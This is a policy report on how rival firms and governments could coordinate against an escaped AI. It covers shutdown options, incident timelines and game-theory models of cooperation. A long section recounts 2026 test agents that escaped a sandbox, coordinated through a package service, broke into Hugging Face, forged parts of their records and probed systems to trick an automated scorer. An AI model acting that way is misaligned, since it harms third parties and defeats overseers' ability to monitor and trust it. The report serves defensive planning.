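# Coordinating the defence against an escaped AI across rival firms and states

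## What would have to be coordinated if an AI escaped its developer's control?

An escaped AI is an AI system that acts on computers outside its operator's control and that the operator cannot promptly stop. No single company or government would have everything needed to deal with one. The firm that built the system would understand it best, but the machines it ran on, the cables between them and the organisations it had broken into would mostly belong to others, including competitors and people abroad. Coordinating the defence means getting those people to share what they know and act quickly in a sensible order.

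As of late 2026, there is no public record of a sustained escape, but there have been smaller incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that November, already calls this a loss of control. An October op-ed, Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, places recently disclosed incidents low on the scale of lost control because people contained them. In one case it cites, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

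Planners work largely from scenarios and exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, a US research organisation. The participants played the senior committee of the National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controlled.

### Agents, weights and escapes

An AI agent is a model similar to a chatbot, but connected to tools so that it can run code, use websites or send messages as well as return text. It takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Organisations already use agents for important work, and in May the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), issued joint guidance on adopting them with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

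An agent runs on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. If an agent has got into outside systems but its model still runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can stop it by switching those servers off, though it may leave damage behind. The developer can't stop a copy running somewhere else this way.

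An AI can disobey its user without having escaped. Fortune (2026) described how Summer Yue, who works at Meta on making agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk and ignore repeated instructions to stop. She was still able to shut it down.

Theft of model weights by people is a different problem, because the thieves decide what their copy does and a government can arrest, sanction or threaten them. An ordinary software fault has nobody directing it, but it has an owner and does not adapt when somebody tries to fix it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, distinguish an escaped AI from misuse and ordinary failure, which both have owners whom an authority can order to act. An escaped AI may have nobody in control to receive the order. In the first hours, all of these can look alike to the victim,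 who sees only that something has logged in and is doing damage.

The policy literature mostly uses the phrase "loss of control", but its definitions differ widely in how severe the situation must be. According to the Hindustan Times article, a United Nations scientific panel uses it to mean that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts a stricter definition from the International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. (The US government's guidance of October 2026 uses a broader term, "control incident", for significant actions that agents take without instruction and that breach the limits set on them.) A firm using the panel's definition would raise the alarm early, while a firm using the stricter one could reasonably keep quiet until the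 situation was dire. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when such an event should trigger an emergency response.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts loss-of-control events into three grades. The lowest, "deviation", covers limited harm. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. Coordination can help most with bounded loss of control, because the harm is serious and there is still a chance of stopping it.

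### Who holds the means

A fictional case illustrates the division of labour. Firm A is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. An agent it built is running on rented servers in three countries, on accounts Firm A does not control. It has entered systems belonging to customers of Firm B, a rival developer.

Firm A knows how the model tends to behave and has the logs from before the escape, but it has no access to the servers. The companies that own the servers could switch them off the same day, but to them the agent looks like an ordinary paying customer. Firm B's customers can see the intrusion and may well attribute it to human criminals. Firm B has a comparable model and people who could study the agent, though it lacks Firm A's weights and logs. A government that can seize a server in the first country cannot do so in the other two.

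The table sets out in general terms what would have to be coordinated. It builds on the escalation ladder of Colgan and colleagues, which matches each way of stopping an AI with who could use it and the most likely reason it would fail.

| Actor | Means it holds | Why it cannot finish the job alone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (Firm A) | Knowledge of the model, logs, power to close accounts and stop its own servers | Copies may run on machines it does not control; the agent may hold credentials nobody has listed |
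| Rival developers (Firm B) | Models of similar strength, skilled staff, a view of their own customers | No access to the developer's weights or logs, and no authority over the servers |
| Cloud companies, data centres, owners of chips | The computing power itself | Each sees only its own machines; an operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Network operators | Power to block traffic to and from a site | Many private parties must act, and one missed path keeps the agent connected |
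| Owners of attacked systems | Evidence of what the agent did; power to disconnect and restore | Each sees one intrusion and may not know that an AI is behind it |
| National agencies | Intelligence, legal orders, contact with many victims | Little of the hardware is theirs, and their orders lose force at the border |
| Foreign governments | The same powers over machines on their own soil | They need a reason to believe the warning and to act on it |

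Of all these means, computing power looks the most promising. Academic and industry researchers, whose proposal was covered in HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, called the computing power relevant to AI "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". That description fits the huge sites where companies train models. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, as Colgan and colleagues point out, so the sites that could host an escaped AI are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect. Cutting grid power may not shut down even a known site, since on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost the grid in two recent events. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) adds that powerful systems run across many computers and can't be shut off at a single point.

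The developer may also lack control over an agent built from its model. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it and runs it on leased machines. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the original developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. In such a case, even the first row of the table would need to be split in two.

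The failures in the right-hand column may not be independent, so having seven actors does not ensure that at least one will succeed. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could cause several of the failures together, by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or by corrupting the records they rely on. Their argument concerns a possible adversary, but if it is right, adding more actors helps only when they can check one another's information.

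### The order of the work

Gruetzemacher divides the response into detection, verification, containment, neutralisation and recovery, which he aligns with the standard US guide to computer security incidents. When the incident involves more than one company, somebody must also work out whose system escaped, and at the end somebody must declare the emergency over. Defensive AI could help at every stage. This is an AI system, still under human control, that people use to detect or contain an escaped AI's activity or repair the damage it causes.

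Detection is already weak. Somani and colleagues found that it relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking, and that models may behave differently in tests than in use. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories quickly locked down their test environments after the summer's incidents, while the ability to notice a loss of control lagged behind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* is somewhat reassuring because it treats a gradual onset as more likely than a sudden one. A gradual onset leaves time to respond if somebody connects the early signs. In the Firm A case, those signs would be an oddity in one company's logs, a new customer at a hosting firm and a strange login elsewhere. Defensive AI could read far more of these records than human analysts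 can, but it would still depend on firms sharing them and on the records being accurate.

Defenders would next have to coordinate attribution. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says that shutting off an AI requires tracing the harmful act to an AI agent, finding the hardware and whoever is responsible for it, and having some means of forcing the machine off. The first two steps depend on evidence that victims may want to erase, since a hospital with an intruder in its network wants to wipe the machines and get back to work. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026), an alert for company lawyers, advises preserving AI-related evidence, which Firm A would need to recognise its own model. Defensive AI could compare traces from hundreds of victims with the model's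 habits, but only Firm A knows the habits and only the victims have the traces, so the comparison cannot start until one side shares.

Containment means stopping the spread and the damage, and the system may survive it. Gruetzemacher would go after what an AI needs in order to operate, chiefly data centres, networks and electricity, in steps that grow with the danger:

- **Class 0** measures are local, up to the isolation of a single facility.
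- **Class 1** measures restrict infrastructure more widely, for example by shutting down cloud regions or cutting networks apart.
- **Class 2** measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power, at a cost he expects to reach billions of people.

He places defensive AI in the lowest class, alongside closer monitoring. Somani and colleagues warn that familiar tools such as firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if the AI gains control of substantial resources before anybody notices. Colgan and colleagues accept that a shutdown is unlikely to work against a system that can re-establish itself faster than people can find it and issue an order. If server owners in two countries act on Monday but those in a third wait until Thursday, the first two groups may have to start again.

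Removal comes after containment, and there will be pressure to skip it because every day of containment hurts people who did nothing wrong, such as the other customers of a hosting company whose machines are off. Gruetzemacher's central warning is that lifting containment while dormant copies remain would return defenders to where they started. Defensive AI could search a very large number of machines for these copies, but it would need each owner's permission, and Firm B's customers might hesitate to let Firm A's software into their networks.

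The owners of the attacked systems do most of the repair work. They must restore data, replace credentials and fix the vulnerabilities, often with less expertise than anyone else involved. AI tools already let security researchers find vulnerabilities at unprecedented scale, according to Legal 500, and the same tools could help a small utility decide what to fix first.

Someone then has to declare the emergency over. Gruetzemacher would keep the measures against a hostile system in place until checks confirm that the threat is gone, and would restart machines in a diagnostic "safe mode". The Eurasia Review op-ed proposes a test for military AI that also suits this case. It requires showing that no process acting on the system's behalf still has the system's authority, and confirming this from independent records. Defensive AI could supply some of the evidence by searching repeatedly and finding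 nothing. But nobody can prove that no copy survives on a disk somewhere, and the hosting company, the hospital and the three governments will probably disagree about how much remaining risk to accept.

### Vermeer's last resorts

Vermeer (2025) considers whether one government could act alone in the most extreme case, where an AI has spread or soon will spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. His RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three options with global reach that the United States might carry out by itself at short notice.

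One option is to build an AI to fight the escaped one. Vermeer describes two versions. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the escaped AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the escaped AI and delete it. The hunter would have an advantage, since its owners could give it whole data centres while the escaped AI would have to find machines wherever it could. But the hunter may need so much independence to win that people could lose control of it too, and restraints strong enough to keep it safe might make it lose. Vermeer thinks this option is more likely to work than the others, but he also calls it highly speculative.

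Shutting down the internet would aim to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. There is no master switch. Vermeer looks at three routes:

- **Routing.** If the largest network companies all withdrew the directions that tell traffic where to go, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
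- **The address book.** The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, nine of them based in the United States, which makes this the more tractable route. Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could simply use the numbers.
- **Physical disconnection.** There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

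Shutting down the internet would do enormous damage, because finance, public safety and industrial control all depend on it. A shutdown would also leave the AI on the machines it had already reached, and the defenders would have to coordinate removing it without the internet. Gruetzemacher is a little more hopeful about partial measures. He thinks defenders could disrupt an AI without a complete shutdown, though he too expects it to keep spreading.

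The third option is an electromagnetic pulse. Nuclear warheads detonated high above the Earth would emit a burst of energy that induces damaging voltages in electronics below. Vermeer calculates that one detonation produces a strong field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take some 50 to 100 of them. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take around 150. The effect is also uncertain, since a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be better shielded than most. The pulse could wreck power grids, which people need more than the AI does, and the launch would look like a first strike to any other nuclear state. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

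Vermeer thinks none of the three is likely to be reliable, so he concludes that authorities would have to depend on fast action with partners, planned before the crisis. He reaches this conclusion partly by elimination, and he did not test how well a coordinated response would perform. He also deliberately left local measures out of his study, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre. These are the obvious measures to try against an agent like Firm A's, which is on identifiable servers in three countries, and each needs a different owner's consent or a different government's order.

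## How was the response run when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

The response with the fullest public record is the one to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a test, using machines and accounts belonging to several other companies. Under the US guidance of October 2026, it was a control incident rather than an escape, because OpenAI could still switch the agents off once it knew what they were doing. Much of what is publicly known about OpenAI's side comes from a technical report the company published in August.

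### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep it away from the internet and other agents. The agents could still fetch software packages through an internal service, which they used to get out of the sandbox.

Signs of trouble had been appearing since May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the package service. Around 26 May, an internal team saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. They saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

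The agents' traffic knocked the service offline on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control over it, so they took it down and cancelled the agents' credentials. On 6 July they warned JFrog, which makes the software. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Some of their colleagues had known about it for weeks. This coordination failure happened inside a single company, where nobody needed a court order to see the logs.

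### The break-in

Once on the internet, the agents took over an application that a customer was hosting with Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. They also found Hugging Face users' login credentials openly available online. On 11 July they got into the systems that run Hugging Face's service. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also copied four private code repositories.

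The best evidence on the scale of the attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a joint report by METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risks. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, attributes about 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI offers to customers.

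OpenAI had records of what its agents were doing, but its staff had not noticed the attack. Hugging Face's staff noticed it with the help of monitoring software that uses language models to sort security signals. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. The agents lost their access on 13 July.

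Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the hijacked application on Modal. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary of its findings, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Staff first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own computers. The company says this allowed it to finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

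Hugging Face dealt with the intrusion on its own machines without knowing whose agents were behind it. It is unclear how much its defence helped end the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they had identified. Activity against Hugging Face dropped significantly a day before the company cut off access. The investigators could not explain why so many runs ended together.

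### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it, but said it did not know which model the system used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, dates this contact to 16 July. At that point, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

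On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity in its research systems, where agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. They had no indication yet of a link to Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face learned that they had been investigating the same incident. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with another company, which OpenAI does not name. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

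OpenAI took nine days from the break-in to find out, including three days after it first contacted Hugging Face. Neither company could have linked the agents to the break-in alone, since one had the agents' files and the other knew which credentials the intruder had stolen. They shared this information only because OpenAI passed on an ordinary security warning. OpenAI's report does not give the date when Hugging Face first saw the server name, so it is unclear whether a more detailed conversation on 17 July would have established the link or come too early.

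The delay mattered because expelling the agents from Hugging Face did not stop them at the source. They kept attacking OpenAI's infrastructure until 19 July and could have moved on to another outside target in the meantime. Schneier, a security expert, thinks the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. This assumes that people know where the model came from. They did not know during the five days before OpenAI's public statement on 21 July, and a government under pressure to respond would have had to guess.

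After the facts of the breach came out, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

### Containment, and who was in charge of it

In the first hours of the response on 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the package service that the agents had used for messages. Later that day they blocked ExploitGym from running and cut most of the research environment's outside connections.

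Finding every running copy of the models took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack and locked away its weights. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. It took nine days to find this last one, even though OpenAI owned the models, employed the people who had started them and controlled the computers.

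On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that the earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. Gruetzemacher's warning about ending containment too early concerns dormant copies of an AI, but in this case a few leftover files were enough to help a different model get back in.

CrowdStrike, a security firm, assisted OpenAI's lawyers and helped check key findings. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws in its software and test the fixes. Modal confirmed that the agents had got into its customer's application but had not compromised its platform. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI also brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme so that Hugging Face could defend itself with OpenAI's models. OpenAI did this after it had identified its agents, and by then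 Hugging Face had already done the urgent work with GLM-5.2.

Neither company's account describes a government directing the response. Hugging Face told law enforcement about the attack, and OpenAI's report does not mention a government role. Officials may still have been involved, because companies can leave such contacts out of their reports. But OpenAI itself made the decisions it describes, such as when to stop the tests and lock up the weights, and neither account mentions anyone with authority over both companies.

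Relations between the companies depended a good deal on their executives. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*, reports that Delangue announced on social media that he was travelling to San Francisco to meet OpenAI. On 25 July he publicly asked for complete records of the agents for independent researchers to study, and for $100 million in computing resources to strengthen the Hugging Face community's defences. OpenAI confirmed that the meeting took place and promised a technical report. Delangue had a large audience and a well-known company behind him, so he could get attention much more easily than the owner of the hijacked application on Modal could have.

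OpenAI has since begun to change how it handles such events internally. Its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the staff on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also specifying who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. It claims that its new monitoring would have caught the relevant activity more than a day before the break-in, but it is judging with hindsight, and when an alert reached the right people in June, they let the run continue.

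### The outside investigation

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes two reports released on 26 August, a 37-page account from OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood. The outside investigators had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the contents of the main message board.

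Hugging Face had concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation. But according to Wijk and colleagues, within hours of setting up the message board the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They expected an automated scorer to reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. In fact, OpenAI had not set up the scorer to check how answers were obtained.

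The outside account is probably closer to the truth, because it draws on the agents' recorded reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the motive from what the agents did on its systems. It still warrants some caution, because the investigators left much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The difference would matter during an attack. A defender who thinks an intruder wants the solutions will guard them and may relax once they are gone, but an intruder looking for clues about a scorer has reason to search far more widely.

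The investigators also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked part of the record of what it did. The examples they saw were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out better forgeries. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. Responders in a real emergency would have little time to work out which records to trust.

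The report can't settle whether the response was well run, because OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, its own investigation and its plans for repair. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not check it. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, although they say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text.

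The only payment the outside investigators took was free use of OpenAI's models for the work, a benefit they value at roughly $400,000. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and they say this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who depend on an invitation are in a weaker position than those with a right to enter.

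### How long other incidents took to surface

The earliest known contact between OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face came two months before the attack. In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller discovered that agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts as early as 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought this looked like a search for ways in, but they saw no sign that it had succeeded.

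OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its August report mentions an agent using a Hugging Face user's credential that day to look for a file, but the researchers say the probing went further than the report describes. Reuters reports that OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties reported them publicly, which is an argument for mandatory reporting.

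Other developers and public bodies have had incidents. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed misconfigured tests going back to April. Notice of an incident involving the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, came 84 days after the event. The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the UK test mentioned by the Eurasia Review op-ed, the response took less than an hour.

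| Incident | Delay | What the delay measures |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute test | Under an hour | Response by the people running the test |
| Attack on Hugging Face, victim's side | About 2 days | Break-in to the agents' loss of access |
| Takeover of OpenAI's package service | 9 days | Takeover to responders recognising it |
| Attack on Hugging Face, developer's side | 9 days | Break-in to OpenAI learning that its agents were responsible |
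| Australian Medicare portal | 84 days | Event to notice |
| Anthropic's three breached organisations | About 3 months or more | Earliest tests concerned to public disclosure |
| Probing of Hugging Face in May | About 4 months | First known probing to its discovery by an outside researcher |

These delays do not all measure the same thing, and a company may know about an incident for some time before announcing it. But those differences cannot account for a gap between an hour and several months. People who were watching the affected machines had the shortest delays. In the May case, no one examined the trail until a man in Bielefeld with no role at either company went looking. In several of these cases, a response plan that starts when the developer raises the alarm would have started very late.

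### How a real escape would differ

OpenAI didn't need a rival's cooperation or a foreign court order to stop its agents, because the models ran on its own computers throughout. If the weights had been running on rented machines in three countries, the difficult work of stopping them would only have begun on 20 July.

The agents did not try very hard to hide from people. They aimed their tampering mostly at the automated scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Both companies worked out what had happened from stolen credentials the agents left in an outside storage account and logs they left on the hijacked application. An AI that wanted to avoid its developer would have good reason to remove such evidence, so attribution may take longer than the nine days it took here.

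The test conditions made attacks on outside systems more likely. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It had also unintentionally given many agents tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says that in early experiments, the instructions it uses in its coding product cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level. This result is preliminary and comes from the company itself, but it is a reason not to use the July attack to estimate how often ordinary products would do the same.

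OpenAI and Hugging Face could also cooperate easily because one was the other's customer. OpenAI's staff had a reason to call, knew whom to call and had little to lose by passing on a list of stolen credentials. A developer that found a competitor's credentials in its agents' files would have more to lose, because reporting them would mean admitting a break-in to the company best placed to profit from it.

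## Would rival firms and states help one another?

Competing developers and mutually suspicious governments have less reason to help one another than OpenAI and Hugging Face had in July. This matters more for the parts of a defence that need everybody to take part than for those that need only one good contributor.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes weakest-link from best-shot public goods, which benefit a whole group whether or not each member contributed. The group gets only as much of a weakest-link good as its smallest contributor provides, but as much of a best-shot good as its largest contributor provides. Closing every server that an escaped AI uses is roughly a weakest-link job, because the AI can keep running if one hosting company leaves its machines on. Finding a way to detect the AI is a best-shot job, because everyone can use a method once one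 laboratory has found and shared it.

### When everyone must help

Suppose three firms each host part of an escaped AI, and containment works only if all three help. A firm loses 2 (in arbitrary units) by helping, and every firm loses 10 if containment fails.

| What the other two firms do | Loss to a firm that helps | Loss to a firm that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Both help | 2 | 10 |
| At least one refuses | 12 | 10 |

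There are two stable outcomes. If all three firms help, each loses 2, and a firm that backed out would lose 10 instead. If nobody helps, each loses 10, and a lone helper would lose 12. All three prefer the first outcome, but if nobody is helping, no firm can bring it about alone.

The result therefore depends on how much the firms trust one another. If *p* is the probability that both of the others help, helping has an expected loss of 2 + 10(1 − *p*) and refusing has a loss of 10, so helping is better when *p* is above 20%. If the other two decide independently, each must be about 45% likely to help for *p* to reach 20%. With six firms, each of the others must be about 72% likely to help, and with twenty firms, about 92%.

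*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) uses a related two-player game to examine whether rivals would hold back from letting AI improve itself. If the damage from each player's decision adds up and the risk is moderate, the result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by going ahead whatever the other does. If one player going ahead is enough to cause all the damage and the risk is high, each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Closing servers resembles the second case, which is more hopeful because reassurance can solve a problem of trust but not a prisoner's dilemma.

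Hirshleifer expected groups to do fairly well under the weakest-link rule, because nobody can refuse to contribute and still enjoy the benefit. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found laboratory support for his expectation, with the least free riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games. In later experiments, pairs often reach the good outcome, but with more than three players, contributions tend to fall quickly to the minimum. An escaped AI could easily involve more than three hosting companies. However, a partial shutdown would achieve more than the model implies, since closing most of the servers would leave the AI with less computing power.

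### When one helper is enough

Now suppose that the same three firms need a method for detecting the AI, and that any one of them could develop it. A firm that does the work loses 2, while the others benefit and lose nothing. If nobody does it, each firm loses 10. Diekmann (1985) analysed this game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each firm would rather do the work than leave it undone, but would most like another firm to do it.

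If the firms can talk, they can simply pick one. If they cannot, and they are identical, the standard prediction is a symmetric mixed equilibrium. Each firm helps with the same probability, set so that the others do equally well by helping or waiting. Let *q* be the probability that a firm does not help:

- Helping costs 2 for certain.
- Waiting costs 10 if neither of the other two helps, which has probability *q*², so its expected cost is 10*q*².
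- The two are equal when *q*² = 0.2, so *q* is about 0.447.
- The probability that nobody helps is *q*³, or about 9%.

With *n* firms, each with probability *q* of not helping, the condition becomes *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.2, and the probability that nobody helps is *q*ⁿ. For six firms, *q* is about 0.725 and the probability that nobody helps is about 14.5%. This probability rises towards 20% as the group grows, so adding possible rescuers makes a rescue less likely. Each firm has an expected loss of 2, the same as if it had helped from the start.

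In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. The rise from 9% to 14.5% in the chance that nobody volunteers is therefore a poor forecast, even if the temptation to wait is real.

One explanation is that some people want to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put subjects in groups of two to eight and gave $10 to all but one member of each group. Any of the others could give up a small sum so that this member got most of the missing $10. Some subjects wanted to do this themselves, even if somebody else would otherwise have done it. Their share ranged from 15%, when helping cost $4 and was anonymous, to 36%, when it cost $1 and the organisers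 named the helpers.

There may be too few frontier developers to count on one of them having this disposition. If 15% of firms had it, a group of three would include no such firm 61% of the time, while a group of thirty would almost always include at least one. Rival firms may also be less willing than the subjects, who gave up a few dollars to help people who were not their competitors. The wider community of security researchers is a better place to look for volunteers, and the outsider who discovered the May probing of Hugging Face may be one.

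### Rivalry, blame and suspicion

The simple model assumes that everyone loses equally from a failure and that the burden of helping is fixed. In practice, a firm may win customers from a rival in trouble. It may also fear being blamed if it helps and something goes wrong.

Suppose that each firm expects to recover 2 of its loss at its rivals' expense, and expects to lose an extra 2 by helping, through legal trouble or bad publicity. It would then lose 4 by helping and 8 if the defence failed. In the weakest-link game, a firm would help only if it were at least 50% sure that both of the others would, up from 20%. In the volunteer's dilemma, the chance that nobody helps would rise from 9% to 35%. If the recovered loss and the extra loss from helping added up to more than 8, a firm would refuse to help whatever the others did. One such refusal would make a weakest-link effort fail, though a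 best-shot effort could still succeed.

The fear of blame is reasonable. California sued OpenAI in November, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A developer that knows this may hesitate to ask for help, because the request could be used as evidence against it. A rival that helps has less to fear from such a lawsuit, but its engineers could damage a customer's systems, and it would have to consider competition law.

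Some companies also doubt their competitors' motives. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, has argued that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could protect their lead by letting them write the rules, as InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports. A firm that thinks this way might see an urgent request to switch off its servers as another attempt to hold it back.

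Governments have more reason to be suspicious. A warning could be a trick to make a country shut down its own data centres, and foreign engineers who arrive to search a network for dormant copies of the AI could also map it for their intelligence service. If a government in the three-player example thinks a warning has a 50% chance of being true, it will help only if it is at least 40% sure that the other two will act. If it thinks the chance is below 20%, it will refuse even if it is certain that the others will act. An incident channel, a standing line through which governments warn each other of serious AI incidents, cannot by itself make a warning believable.

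A government may also worry about falling behind. InfoCom reports that Donald Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development on the grounds that China could get ahead. Closing some servers for a week is a smaller sacrifice than a long slowdown, but a government with this worry will still want to know whether the other side is closing its servers too.

### Reasons to expect some help

Shared danger can restrain competitors even if they care only about profit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. When the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is intermediate, either racing or restraint can be stable, and if it is high enough, racing is no longer stable.

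This is encouraging, but the model covers the pace of development, not help in an emergency. The disaster in the model also ruins both firms. An agent that has broken into a few of a competitor's customers is a much weaker common threat, so firms may not help early on, when helping would take the least effort. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time. Defenders could have a similar problem if they cannot see whether the others are doing their part.

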